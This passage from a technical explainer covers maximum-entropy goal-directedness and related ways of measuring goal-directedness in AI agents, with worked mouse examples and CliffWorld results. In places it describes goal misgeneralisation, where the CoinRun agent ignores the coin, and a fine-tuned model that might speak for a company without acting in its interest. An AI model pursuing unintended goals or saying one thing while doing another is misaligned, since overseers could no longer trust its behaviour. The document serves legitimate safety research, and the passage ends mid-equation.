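# Testing measures of goal-directedness on agents whose objectives are known

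## Goals, rewards and what it means to test a measure

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system organises its behaviour around achieving some goal. Researchers in AI safety want to measure it because, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, it plays a part in many of the harms people fear from AI. Some proposed measures compare what a system does with what a goal-seeker would do, while others test for traces of a goal inside the system. Such a measure needs checking before anyone relies on it. One check is to run it on a known-objective agent, one whose makers fixed its objective by computing its behaviour, training it or instructing it. A low score for the goal the agent was built to pursue suggests that something has gone wrong, though identifying the problem takes some care.

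*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and a coin lies at the far right. The obstacles between them kill the character on contact, and the only reward is for reaching the coin. A program trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error, plays almost perfectly after enough practice on enough levels. Suppose a measure of goal-directedness then gives this program 0.9 out of 1 for "pursues the coin". How would anyone know whether that score is right?

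### Reward, utility and learned goal

The standard mathematical description of such a game is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice. It has states s (the positions of the character, obstacles and coin), actions a (run, jump), a rule giving the probability of each next state s′, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of CoinRun in which R is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else.

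A policy, written π(a | s), is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each state. It may be random: at this gap, jump with probability 0.95 and keep running with probability 0.05. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so as to raise the expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999, and the best player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. At that discount a coin worth 10 counts for about 9.5 on the shortest levels and about 6.1 on the longest, so the agent gains by hurrying.

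The game's designers chose the reward function. An observer watching the agent has to guess its goal, and can write the guess as a utility function, the numbers that the observer supposes the agent is maximising. This guess may differ from the reward. One observer might assign the agent a utility of 1 for touching the coin, and another might assign it a utility of 1 for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Every run therefore earned the same under both utility functions, so no number of runs on those levels could show which observer was right.

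Training also gives the agent a learned goal, which is whatever it actually pursues. This may match the reward, one of the observers' guesses, or neither. Langosco and colleagues call the training reward the "intended objective" and the reward that the agent appears to optimise in a new setting its "behavioural objective". When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

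### Which goal, and how strongly

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from a system's behaviour which reward function it is maximising. Without further assumptions the problem has no unique answer, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the conditions under which an experimenter who designs environments and watches the agent in them could, in principle, identify its goal. The agent would have to maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the environments would have to be fully observable. They think language-model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions.

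MacDermott and colleagues distinguish measuring goal-directedness from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to identify the goal a system is optimising. Their own work concerns the extent to which the system can be seen as optimising a goal. If a program presses buttons at random, inverse reinforcement learning can still return the reward function that best fits the presses, but a measure of goal-directedness should return a value close to zero.

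Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal overlaps in practice with identifying the goal, because a strength score is relative to some utility function, which someone has to choose or search for. Arghal and colleagues list capability as a confounder of behavioural measures, since an agent that dies at the first obstacle on every level may be indifferent to the coin or just bad at jumping.

### The intentional stance and its rival

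Several of the behavioural measures draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what a thing will do. One is to work from its physical make-up, and another is to assume that it will work as its designer meant it to, as people do with alarm clocks. The third, the intentional stance, is to treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its surroundings and what it ought to want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. In CoinRun, an observer can predict that the agent will jump a gap because it wants the coin on the other side, without knowing anything about the neural network that controls the character. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

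Dennett himself raised the objection that the strategy fits everything, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. If we assume the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, we correctly predict that it will stay put. He replied that this story adds no predictive power, because everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

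That reply implies that a score should count only how much a supposed goal improves on some prediction that leaves goals out. MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better than chance an observer predicts an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which Xu and Rivera (2024) describe in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, instead gives the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", meaning a policy that optimises nothing.

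People who build on Dennett tend to think that whether a system is goal-directed depends a good deal on the observer. Xu and Rivera read Dennett's intentional stance as the claim, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) gives the idea a mathematical form and likewise treats a description in terms of goals as an optional perspective rather than an inherent property of the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be considered objective, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits the system.

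Dennett was more of a realist than this. He wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is a matter of objective fact. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. He did concede that two interpretations may sometimes fit a system about equally well, with no fact to decide between them. Similarly, "wants the coin" and "wants to reach the end" fit an agent about equally well for anyone who looks only at levels where the coin lies at the end, and nothing in those levels decides between them.

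On Dennett's version, a score of 0.9 is correct if assuming the agent has the goal improves prediction by that amount, and mistaken if it doesn't. The score depends on which utility function, baseline and range of situations the observer chooses, but it can still be wrong once those are stated.

The range of situations matters a great deal. Dispositionalists, who hold a closely related view, identify a desire with a pattern of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, one of the theories of desire that *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. If an agent has only encountered coins at the end of the level, its behavior gives little evidence of what it would do about a coin in the middle.

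On the rival view, a goal is a fact about a system's inner workings. Dennett compared belief, on the corresponding view, to having a virus, which is an internal fact that an outsider can often guess well. One developed form of this view of belief, representationalism, holds that a believer has an internal representation of what it believes, and that this representation plays the right part in reasoning and action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this picture.

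According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on desire, the most widely held theory makes dispositions to act the only essential feature of wanting something. Goals resemble desires more than beliefs, so a purely behavioural measure of goals is consistent with this theory. In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea uses "outcome-directedness" for what shows in behaviour alone and reserves "goal-directedness" for accounts that require real internal representations. In Shea's terms, MEG measures outcome-directedness.

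If goals are internal states of a system, the score of 0.9 is at best evidence that the agent has one. On this view, the agent pursues the coin if some internal state represents the coin and steers the character towards it. A natural check would be to find that state, alter it and see whether the agent changes course. A high score for a system with no such state would be a false positive, even if the score predicted the system's behaviour well.

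Looking inside a system for its goal is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that two systems may pursue the same goal through entirely different mechanisms, so what a researcher learns to recognise in one may be absent from the other. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to search for cheese may be aware only of searching for something yellow.

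They also ran a small experiment, training up to 1,000 neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then training another classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. That classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against being able to find goals inside a system, because the networks only sorted data points and didn't pursue anything in an environment. The experiment also tested weights, whereas Xu and Rivera, like Arghal and colleagues, look at activations, the values a network computes as it runs.

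### Four ways to know an objective

Either camp can learn something from an agent whose objective is already known, but "known" covers at least four different situations.

The simplest way to get an agent with a known objective is to compute its policy. An experimenter writes down an MDP with a reward function, and an algorithm works out the best action in every state, often by working backwards from the last step. In a small world, the resulting agent can be just a table that lists an action for each state. MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on optimal policies in a small grid with a cliff along one edge, and on ε-greedy policies, which act at random a fraction ε of the time and otherwise take the best action. In this setting, the experimenter knows the reward for certain, and knows that the optimal policy maximises it.

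However, the same table may maximise other rewards equally well. For example, a table for reaching the coin also maximises a reward for reaching the end of the level whenever the coin is there. Knowing the objective gives good reason to expect that the optimal table will outscore a copy that moves at random a third of the time, but it does not determine whether the table should score 0.9 or 0.7. Somebody who thinks of goals as inner states may also deny that the table has a goal at all, since it contains only moves and nothing that represents a coin.

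A trained agent's goal is harder to know. Its makers know which reward they used and can check that the agent collects it on the training levels, but this does not tell them what it learned to pursue. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its makers rewarded. The CoinRun agent is the standard example, but its behaviour can be interpreted in more than one way. Langosco and colleagues considered whether it was heading for a tall, left-facing wall rather than simply moving right, and further experiments favoured moving right. They also mention that an agent trained with the coin in a fixed place might not recognise it elsewhere. On Stalnaker's definition, an agent could want the coin and still run past it because it believes that coins are always at the end of the level.

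With a language model, an experimenter can state the objective in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues give GPT-OSS-20B, a model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text and the task of reaching a goal square one move at a time. They know the exact instruction, but not whether the model adopts it as a goal or how the model interprets it. "Get the coin", for example, doesn't specify whether any other coin would do as well, or whether the coin is worth having tomorrow. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same questions about a mouse and its cheese, where the goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to hunger. The model also has tendencies from its earlier training, which may conflict with the prompt. If it doesn't reach the goal square, the failure can look the same whether the model navigates poorly or is only weakly committed to the goal.

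The remaining method is fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples chosen to make it favour a particular authority or objective, such as the interests of one company. Researchers use the term model organism, borrowed from biology, for a model that they train or prompt to have a known trait so that they can check a test for that trait. The developers of a fine-tuned model know which examples they used and what preference they intended, but they still have to find out whether the model acquired that preference and whether it extends to situations unlike the examples. The model might also learn to speak in favour of the company without acting in the company's interests when it has the chance.

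*AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026) argues that present AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, even when they start to pursue goals that conflict with what people want, whereas living things have purposes of their own. We can measure how strongly a system pursues an outcome without deciding whether the purpose is its own.

A test of a goal-directedness measure needs ground truth, which is a correct answer established independently of the measure. A benchmark is circular if its correct answers rest on the same assumptions as the measure. Passing such a benchmark shows little. For example, a researcher might generate agents from a formula for goal-directed behaviour and then score them with a measure that contains the same formula.

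## Maximum-entropy goal-directedness: definition, proofs and a worked case

Judging whether a test of MEG is circular in this way requires knowing MEG's formula for goal-directed behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues, who presented the measure at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, adapted that formula from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning. Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse observes which side the cheese is on, then makes one move.

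### From a goal to a prediction

The observer first picks variables, including a decision D and a target T. Here D is the mouse's move, either towards the cheese or away from it, and T is whether the mouse gets the cheese. A utility function then assigns a number to each value of T, in this case +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

A utility function alone predicts only what an optimal agent would do. MacDermott and colleagues did not want to assume that only optimal agents are goal-directed, so they consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. The mouse's expected utility can range from −1, if it always misses, to +1, if it never misses. For each level u in that range, they take the policy that earns exactly u on average and is otherwise as random as possible.

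"As random as possible" means having the highest entropy, where the entropy of a policy is the average of −log π(a | s) over the actions it takes. Entropy is highest for a mouse that chooses by tossing a coin and zero for one with a fixed habit. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957, is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits one's assumptions, because any other choice adds further assumptions. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also mention a justification from game theory. A forecaster who picks the highest-entropy distribution minimises the expected loss when an adversary can choose the truth from all the distributions that fit the data.

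This gives a family of model agents, all pursuing the same utility with different degrees of competence. The observer finds the member of the family that best predicts the real agent and subtracts the score that uniform guessing would have earned:

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ ( log π′(D | s) − log 1/|D| ) ]

Here π is the real agent's policy, Π_U is the family of model agents for utility U, |D| is the number of options at a decision, and the sum runs over all the decisions the agent makes. E_π is an average over the situations the real agent encounters and the actions it takes in them. Because of the logarithm, a forecaster scores higher for giving more probability to the action the agent then takes, and much lower for a confident mistake. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave that action a probability of 0.8 scores −0.22, and one who gave it 0.2 scores −1.61.

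### A mouse that usually goes to the cheese

Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. When there is only one decision, the most random policy with a given expected utility always has the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

This is a soft-optimal policy, which makes better actions exponentially more likely. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the policy favours them. At β = 0 the model mouse chooses either action with equal probability, at large β it almost always takes the better action, and at negative β it takes the worse one more often.

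With payoffs of +1 and −1, the model mouse's odds of heading for the cheese are e^β to e^−β, or e^2β to 1. The real mouse's odds are 4 to 1. The best match therefore has e^2β = 4, which gives β = ln 2, about 0.69, and an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The average log-probability that this model gives to the real mouse's moves is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

A coin-tossing model would have scored ln ½ ≈ −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG. A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, as the bit is for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

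MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. On that reading, each move of this mouse multiplies the odds in favour of the β = ln 2 model by about 1.2 on average (e^0.19), so a dozen moves multiply them by about ten.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese is predicted perfectly by a model with infinite β, so its log-probability is 0 and its MEG is 0.69. The same arithmetic gives the scores in between:

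| Chance of going to the cheese | Best β | MEG (nats) | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 28% |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.37 | 53% |
| 99% | 2.30 | 0.64 | 92% |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 | 100% |

The score is not proportional to the success rate. A mouse that gets the cheese four times in five scores little more than a quarter of the maximum, because an observer could still mistake its behaviour for luck over a short stretch.

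### Agents that make several decisions

In a Markov decision process the value of a move depends on what the agent does afterwards, and a model agent that makes mistakes now will also make mistakes later. The soft-optimal policy takes this into account by working backwards. At the last step, the value Q of an action is just its expected utility. At earlier steps it is

Q_β(s, d) = E[ U + (1/β) · log Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_β(s′, d′)) ]

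where s′ is the next state and d′ runs over the actions available there. The agent then picks each action with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_β). Gleave and Toyer point out that this is the ordinary method for computing an optimal policy with one change: the logarithm of the sum of exponentials stands where the value of the best next action would normally go. It behaves like a softened maximum.

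To illustrate the recursion, suppose the mouse must take two steps in a row towards the cheese to reach it, with a utility of 1 for the cheese and 0 otherwise, and let β = ln 3. After a good first step, the odds of another good step are 3 to 1. For the first step, the total weight is 3 + 1 = 4 on a good start and 1 + 1 = 2 on a bad one, so the odds of a good step are 2 to 1. The model mouse therefore reaches the cheese with probability ⅔ × ¾ = ½, against ¼ for a random mouse. It is less likely to take a good first step than to follow it with a good second step, because a mistake after a good start can still keep it from the cheese.

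Randomness here means causal entropy, which is the randomness of the agent's choices given what it knows when it makes them. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the randomness of the whole course of events, including the environment's, would make the model agent favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that in an MDP there is exactly one maximum-entropy policy for each attainable expected utility, and that it has the soft-optimal form. The search through the whole family therefore reduces to a search for one number, β. Their algorithm does this by gradient ascent, which means taking repeated small steps uphill. The slope of the predictive score with respect to β turns out to be

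E_π[U] − E_πβ[U]

that is, what the real agent earns minus what the model agent earns. If the real agent does better, the algorithm raises β, and if it does worse, the algorithm lowers β. For the one-move mouse at 80%, starting from β = 0, the model earns 0 and the mouse 0.6, so a full-sized step takes β to 0.6. The model then earns 0.54, the next step takes β to 0.66, and the steps shrink as β approaches 0.69. The score has a single peak as a function of β, so the search cannot settle on a wrong one. For an optimal agent β grows without limit, but the score still converges to a finite value.

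The comparison needs only recordings of the real agent, but the experimenter must be able to run different policies in the environment to represent the model agent. MacDermott and colleagues also expect the computation to become intractable in large environments.

The slope depends on the real agent only through its expected utility. Gleave and Toyer derive the corresponding result for the predictive score itself, which for a fixed reward equals the agent's expected return minus a quantity that does not depend on what the agent does. So any two agents that earn the same expected utility in the same environment get the same MEG for that utility, however differently they behave.

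If the cheese is on the right 80% of the time, a mouse that ignores it and always goes right will get it 80% of the time and score 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that looks for the cheese but goes the wrong way one time in five gets the same score. MEG distinguishes the two mice only if the observer also tests the goal of being on the right-hand side, for which the first mouse scores the maximum of 0.69 and the second about 0.07.

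### The proved properties

MacDermott and colleagues list three properties that a measure of goal-directedness should have, and prove that MEG has them. One is that the score does not change when the utility function is multiplied by a nonzero number or shifted by a constant. Utility functions usually have no natural unit or zero point, so a mouse that values cheese at 20 and no cheese at 10 has the same preferences as one that values them at +1 and −1.

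A more obvious design fails this requirement. It drops the family of model agents, puts the utility function directly into the soft-optimal formula with β fixed at 1, and measures how well the formula predicts behaviour. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the log-probability is then −0.13, but doubling the utility raises it to −0.018, so the mouse appears more strongly directed at the doubled utility function than at the original. For the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, doubling the utility lowers the score to −0.82, which is below chance.

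MEG avoids this problem. To prove this, let U₂ = aU₁ + b. A policy has expected utility u under U₁ exactly when it has expected utility au + b under U₂. Fixing the expected utility therefore selects the same set of policies in either case, with the same most random policy. Both utility functions give the same family of model agents, and so the same best predictor and the same score. In the mouse example, doubling the payoffs halves the best β.

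MEG also lies between zero and the sum of log |D| over all decisions. It cannot be negative because the family always includes the uniform policy, whose score is subtracted, and it cannot exceed the sum because no log-probability exceeds 0. A uniformly random agent scores zero, and an agent following the only optimal policy reaches the maximum. The score is lower if several policies are optimal, on the reasoning that success is then more likely to be accidental. For example, a mouse that always reaches the cheese scores ln(4/3), or 0.29, if three of its four possible moves lead there, and ln 4, or 1.39, if only one does.

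The upper bound on MEG grows with the number of decisions and options. An agent with four options at each of 20 steps, for example, could reach 27.7 nats. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that a larger problem offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal, but it makes raw scores hard to compare across environments of different sizes.

The third requirement is that a system should not count as pursuing an outcome it cannot affect. If the decisions have no causal influence on the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The most random of these is the uniform policy, so the family of maximum-entropy policies contains only that policy and MEG is zero.

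Rajcic and Søgaard challenge this property with odd cases. In a grid with no cheese, they argue, random wandering is indistinguishable from optimal pursuit, and a score of zero for every possible behaviour means only that all behaviours are equally directed at the cheese. That seems to misread the scale. A score of zero means that assuming the goal does not help predict the mouse's behaviour, so no behaviour counts as directed at the cheese. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse's choices do lead to different states in this case, so they think the score depends on how one formalises "affecting" the utility. That is right if the utility distinguishes between the routes, but if it counts only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, every policy yields the same utility and the score is zero for the same reason as before.

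A separate theorem concerns what MacDermott and colleagues call pseudo-terminal goals. Suppose an agent's decisions can affect a distant target only through intermediate variables, as when a mouse can affect its payoff only through its final position. If the observer allows any utility function over each, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variables as towards the target. The proof gives each intermediate outcome the average utility of what follows from it. Every policy has the same expected utility under this new function as under the old one, so every model agent available for the target is also available for the intermediate variables. The best model for the intermediate variables therefore predicts at least as well as the best model for the target.

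This is useful in practice because an observer does not need to look arbitrarily far ahead. An agent directed at some result next week will also appear directed at tomorrow's state, as long as the agent influences next week only through that state. The same theorem implies that, in such cases, MEG cannot distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means.

### Why avoiding the cheese scores as well as finding it

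A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting cheese. The best-fitting model has β = −ln 2, and its predictions are exactly as good as those for the cheese-seeking mouse. This follows from scale invariance, because multiplying a utility function by −1 turns seeking into avoiding without changing the score.

MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that an agent's performance is accidental. A mouse that reliably misses the cheese is surely doing something on purpose. They accept that one might prefer to call the mouse negatively goal-directed, and suggest multiplying the score by −1 whenever an agent gets less utility than a random policy would, but they leave the measure unsigned for simplicity. A test on an agent with a known objective should therefore check the sign of β as well as the score, because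 an agent that learned the opposite of its objective could otherwise pass.

### When the utility function is unknown

Often nobody knows which utility function to try. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that someone suspects of influencing its users' preferences, without knowing quite in which direction. They extend the definition by taking the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, which can include every possible function of the target variables. When the target has two values, as with cheese or no cheese, scale invariance leaves only three functions to try: one that assigns higher utility to cheese, one that assigns higher utility to no cheese, and one that assigns them equal utility.

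For an agent that takes instructions, the target variables must include the instruction. A robot that is sometimes told to fetch a red block and sometimes a blue one may show no overall preference for either colour, and its goal-directedness appears only when the utility can depend on the instruction.

With many states, listing utility functions is impractical, so the algorithm represents the utility by a neural network and adjusts the network's parameters together with β. As before, following the slope raises the utility of what the real agent brings about more often than the model agent does, and lowers the utility of what it brings about less often. But because a neural network's output depends on its parameters in a complicated way, the score can now have many separate peaks instead of one, and gradient ascent may stop on a low one.

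The network the search ends with represents a utility function in the class, so the true maximum is at least as high as that network's score. The algorithm therefore gives a lower bound, which is only approximate when the experimenter estimates the Q-values by sampling. This makes a high score more informative than a low one. If the score is near zero, the agent may have no goal, or the search may have failed to find it.

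### The choice of variables

The observer's choice of targets needs some limit, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. For example, if a language model always outputs the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), a utility function that rewards exactly those tokens in reply to each prompt predicts the model perfectly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a reply of 100 tokens, its MEG would be about 1,080 nats, whether the reply is a plan for a bank robbery or gibberish. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model with respect to the text it outputs. They restrict the targets to variables other than the actions, such as the states of an environment, and mention penalties for complicated utility functions as an alternative.

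MEG may also be misleadingly low if an agent strongly pursues something that nobody thought to measure. The score depends, too, on how finely the observer describes the agent's options. Suppose a mouse in an open grid can step in four directions, one of which leads to the cheese, and it takes that one 80% of the time. If the observer records each move only as "towards the cheese" or "elsewhere", the mouse's MEG is 0.19, as before. Recording the direction raises it to 0.67, because chance is then one in four instead of one in two. Even as a share of the maximum, the score for the same behaviour rises from 28% to 48%.

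MacDermott and colleagues respond by treating MEG as a measure of the evidence of goal-directedness that a given set of variables provides, so a system with a low score may still be goal-directed. This seems the right way to read the score, but it makes the score hard to interpret unless the variables are reported with it.

The definition also assumes one decision-maker in an environment that does not respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each able to see the other's decisions, and note that the causal model then contains a loop. An experimenter could still calculate MEG by holding one mouse's policy fixed and treating it as part of the other's environment. But the model agents that MEG compares would then face an opponent that never adjusts to them, which would substantially distort the case of competing mice.

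### A yes-or-no alternative

MEG grew partly out of an earlier proposal in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice, slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time, and usually finds the cheese on the right. If the cheese is usually on the left instead, and the mouse has the chance to learn this, it starts going left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. The test would also rule out the habitual mouse that always goes right. It can also separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, and the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, then it wanted the position only for the cheese.

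The criterion that Kenton and colleagues propose in *Discovering Agents* gives a yes-or-no answer, which depends on which variables the modeller labels as "mechanisms", the settings that govern how the other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that the same causal model can be drawn with or without these labels, and that the answer changes accordingly. They concede that the older criterion has an advantage when circumstances change, because MEG describes behaviour only in the range of situations where it was measured. However, Kenton and colleagues' criterion would be awkward for testing agents with known objectives. A policy that no longer learns cannot adapt to a change in how its actions work, so they generally count the training process, not the finished policy, as the agent. Most computed and trained policies would therefore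 not count as agents, whatever their objectives.

### How far the proofs go

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* notes that varying definitions make it hard to establish ground truth for goal-directedness, so researchers have to rely heavily on properties like these to judge a measure. The proofs rule out some serious defects. Changing the units of utility cannot inflate a MEG score, and no agent can be scored as goal-directed toward an outcome it cannot influence.

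The proven properties are not unique to MEG. A much cruder measure takes the distance between an agent's expected utility and that of a random policy, and divides it by the distance from the random policy's utility to the best attainable value, or to the worst if the agent does worse than random. This measure is also unaffected by rescaling, gives zero to a random agent and a fixed maximum to an optimal one, and can be set to zero where the agent has no influence. The argument about intermediate variables also applies to it. Yet the crude measure gives the 80% mouse 0.6 of the maximum, while MEG gives it 0.28 of the maximum. The proofs do not establish which figure is better. The case for MEG's figure depends on treating goal-directedness as a matter of predictive evidence, which someone who thinks of goals as inner states has no particular reason to do.

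*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) cites MEG among approaches that often equate goal-directedness with task performance and ignore differences in ability. This criticism is accurate when the utility function is known, because within one environment MEG then depends only on the agent's expected utility. A mouse that tries hard but has a poor sense of smell and a mouse that has a good sense of smell but doesn't always try will both score 0.19 if they reach the cheese 80% of the time. The parameter β allows MEG to count imperfect agents as goal-directed, but it doesn't distinguish incompetence from indifference.

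MEG's baseline is also open to question. Dennett's answer to the lectern that "wants" to stay put was that everybody could already predict its behaviour without mentioning desires. MEG compares a goal with uniform guessing, which predicts much less well than what everybody already knows about lecterns. If an observer models the lectern as choosing each minute between staying and moving, it always stays, so it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per minute for the goal of remaining where it is. If the observer models staying as its only option, it scores ln 1, or zero. Every theorem holds in both models, so choosing between them requires prior knowledge that lecterns don't make choices.

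## Tests on agents computed to maximise a known reward

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on computed policies in CliffWorld, a grid with four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, the goal is in the top right corner, and the squares between them are a cliff. A wind blows towards the cliff and, with probability 0.3, carries the agent one square further up than its own move would. The agent earns +10 for each step it spends on the goal square, −10 for each step on a cliff square and −1 for each step anywhere else. A good policy therefore moves down, crosses the grid at a distance from the cliff and comes back up to the goal.

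MacDermott and colleagues gave each policy two scores. The known-utility score uses the environment's reward. The unknown-utility score comes from a search with a neural network, which here has one hidden layer of 256 units and assigns a utility to each square. The search result depends on the network's random starting values, so the researchers averaged several runs.

### Optimal policies and wider goals

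In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues varied only the task and computed an optimal policy for each version. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, extending it along the top row and down the right-hand column.

| Length of goal region | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
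| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

All four agents perform their tasks perfectly, yet the known-utility score falls from 37.8 for the agent with the one-square goal to 16.8 for the agent with the three-square goal. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation. This accounts for the fall but not for the rise to 18.9 at four squares, which they do not discuss. The rise cannot be sampling noise, because the known-utility calculation has no random element. The number of goal squares may be a poor guide to how easy the task is. Enlarging the goal changes both how soon the agent arrives and how many moves will keep it there, and these changes may affect the score differently.

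The unknown-utility score barely changes. With a four-square goal, the optimal policy still consistently heads for the same few goal squares, the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by accident than the real reward, so it predicts the agent better and scores 35.4, compared with 18.9 for the real reward. An observer who took the best-scoring utility function to be the agent's objective would correctly predict where the agent goes but misidentify the reward it was computed to maximise.

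At one square the order is reversed, and the unknown-utility score is lower. This could not happen if the search had worked perfectly. A network of that size should be able to represent the real reward on a grid of 40 squares, so the best utility function must score at least 37.8. The search reached 34.3 on average, which is at least 3.5 nats (about 9%) too low. For an agent with an unknown objective, nobody could have told that this score was below the maximum.

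### Noisy policies

In the other experiment, MacDermott and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied the agent. They used ε-greedy policies with ε, the fraction of random moves, ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

| ε | Known-utility MEG (nats) | Unknown-utility MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
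| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, apart from a tiny rise in the known-utility score at the end. A sensible measure should behave this way, but the size of the scores is more puzzling. An agent with ε = 0.1 takes the best action more than nine times in ten, but it scores only 2.4 for the reward it was computed to maximise, compared with 37.8 for the noiseless agent with a one-square goal.

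The unknown-utility score falls much less. If there are four possible moves, an observer who knew the noisy policy exactly would gain 1.04 nats per decision over guessing, which is 75% of the 1.39 available from a noiseless agent. The fitted utility function scores 26.1, or 76% of the 34.3 that the search found for the noiseless agent. So the noisy agent's behaviour is still highly predictable, and some utility function over squares predicts it well, but the real reward does not. With more noise, the fitted score drops faster than predictability. At ε = 0.5, the fitted score is 8% of its noiseless value, while an observer who knew the policy would still get about 23% of the noiseless gain.

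### Errors that do not fit the model

The fall may be steep because an ε-greedy agent's mistakes don't fit the policies MEG uses to predict behaviour. Those policies are soft-optimal, so they make a mistake less often the more reward it loses. An ε-greedy agent acts randomly with the same probability in every state, regardless of how much reward a mistake there would lose.

Consider an agent that makes two independent choices. Getting the first right is worth 10 and getting the second right is worth 1. The agent gets each right 95% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.95 × 11 = 10.45. A soft-optimal agent with rationality β gets the large choice right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10β)) and the small one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). As the previous section explained, the best-fitting β is the one at which the model agent earns as much as the real agent:

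10/(1 + e^(−10β)) + 1/(1 + e^(−β)) = 10.45

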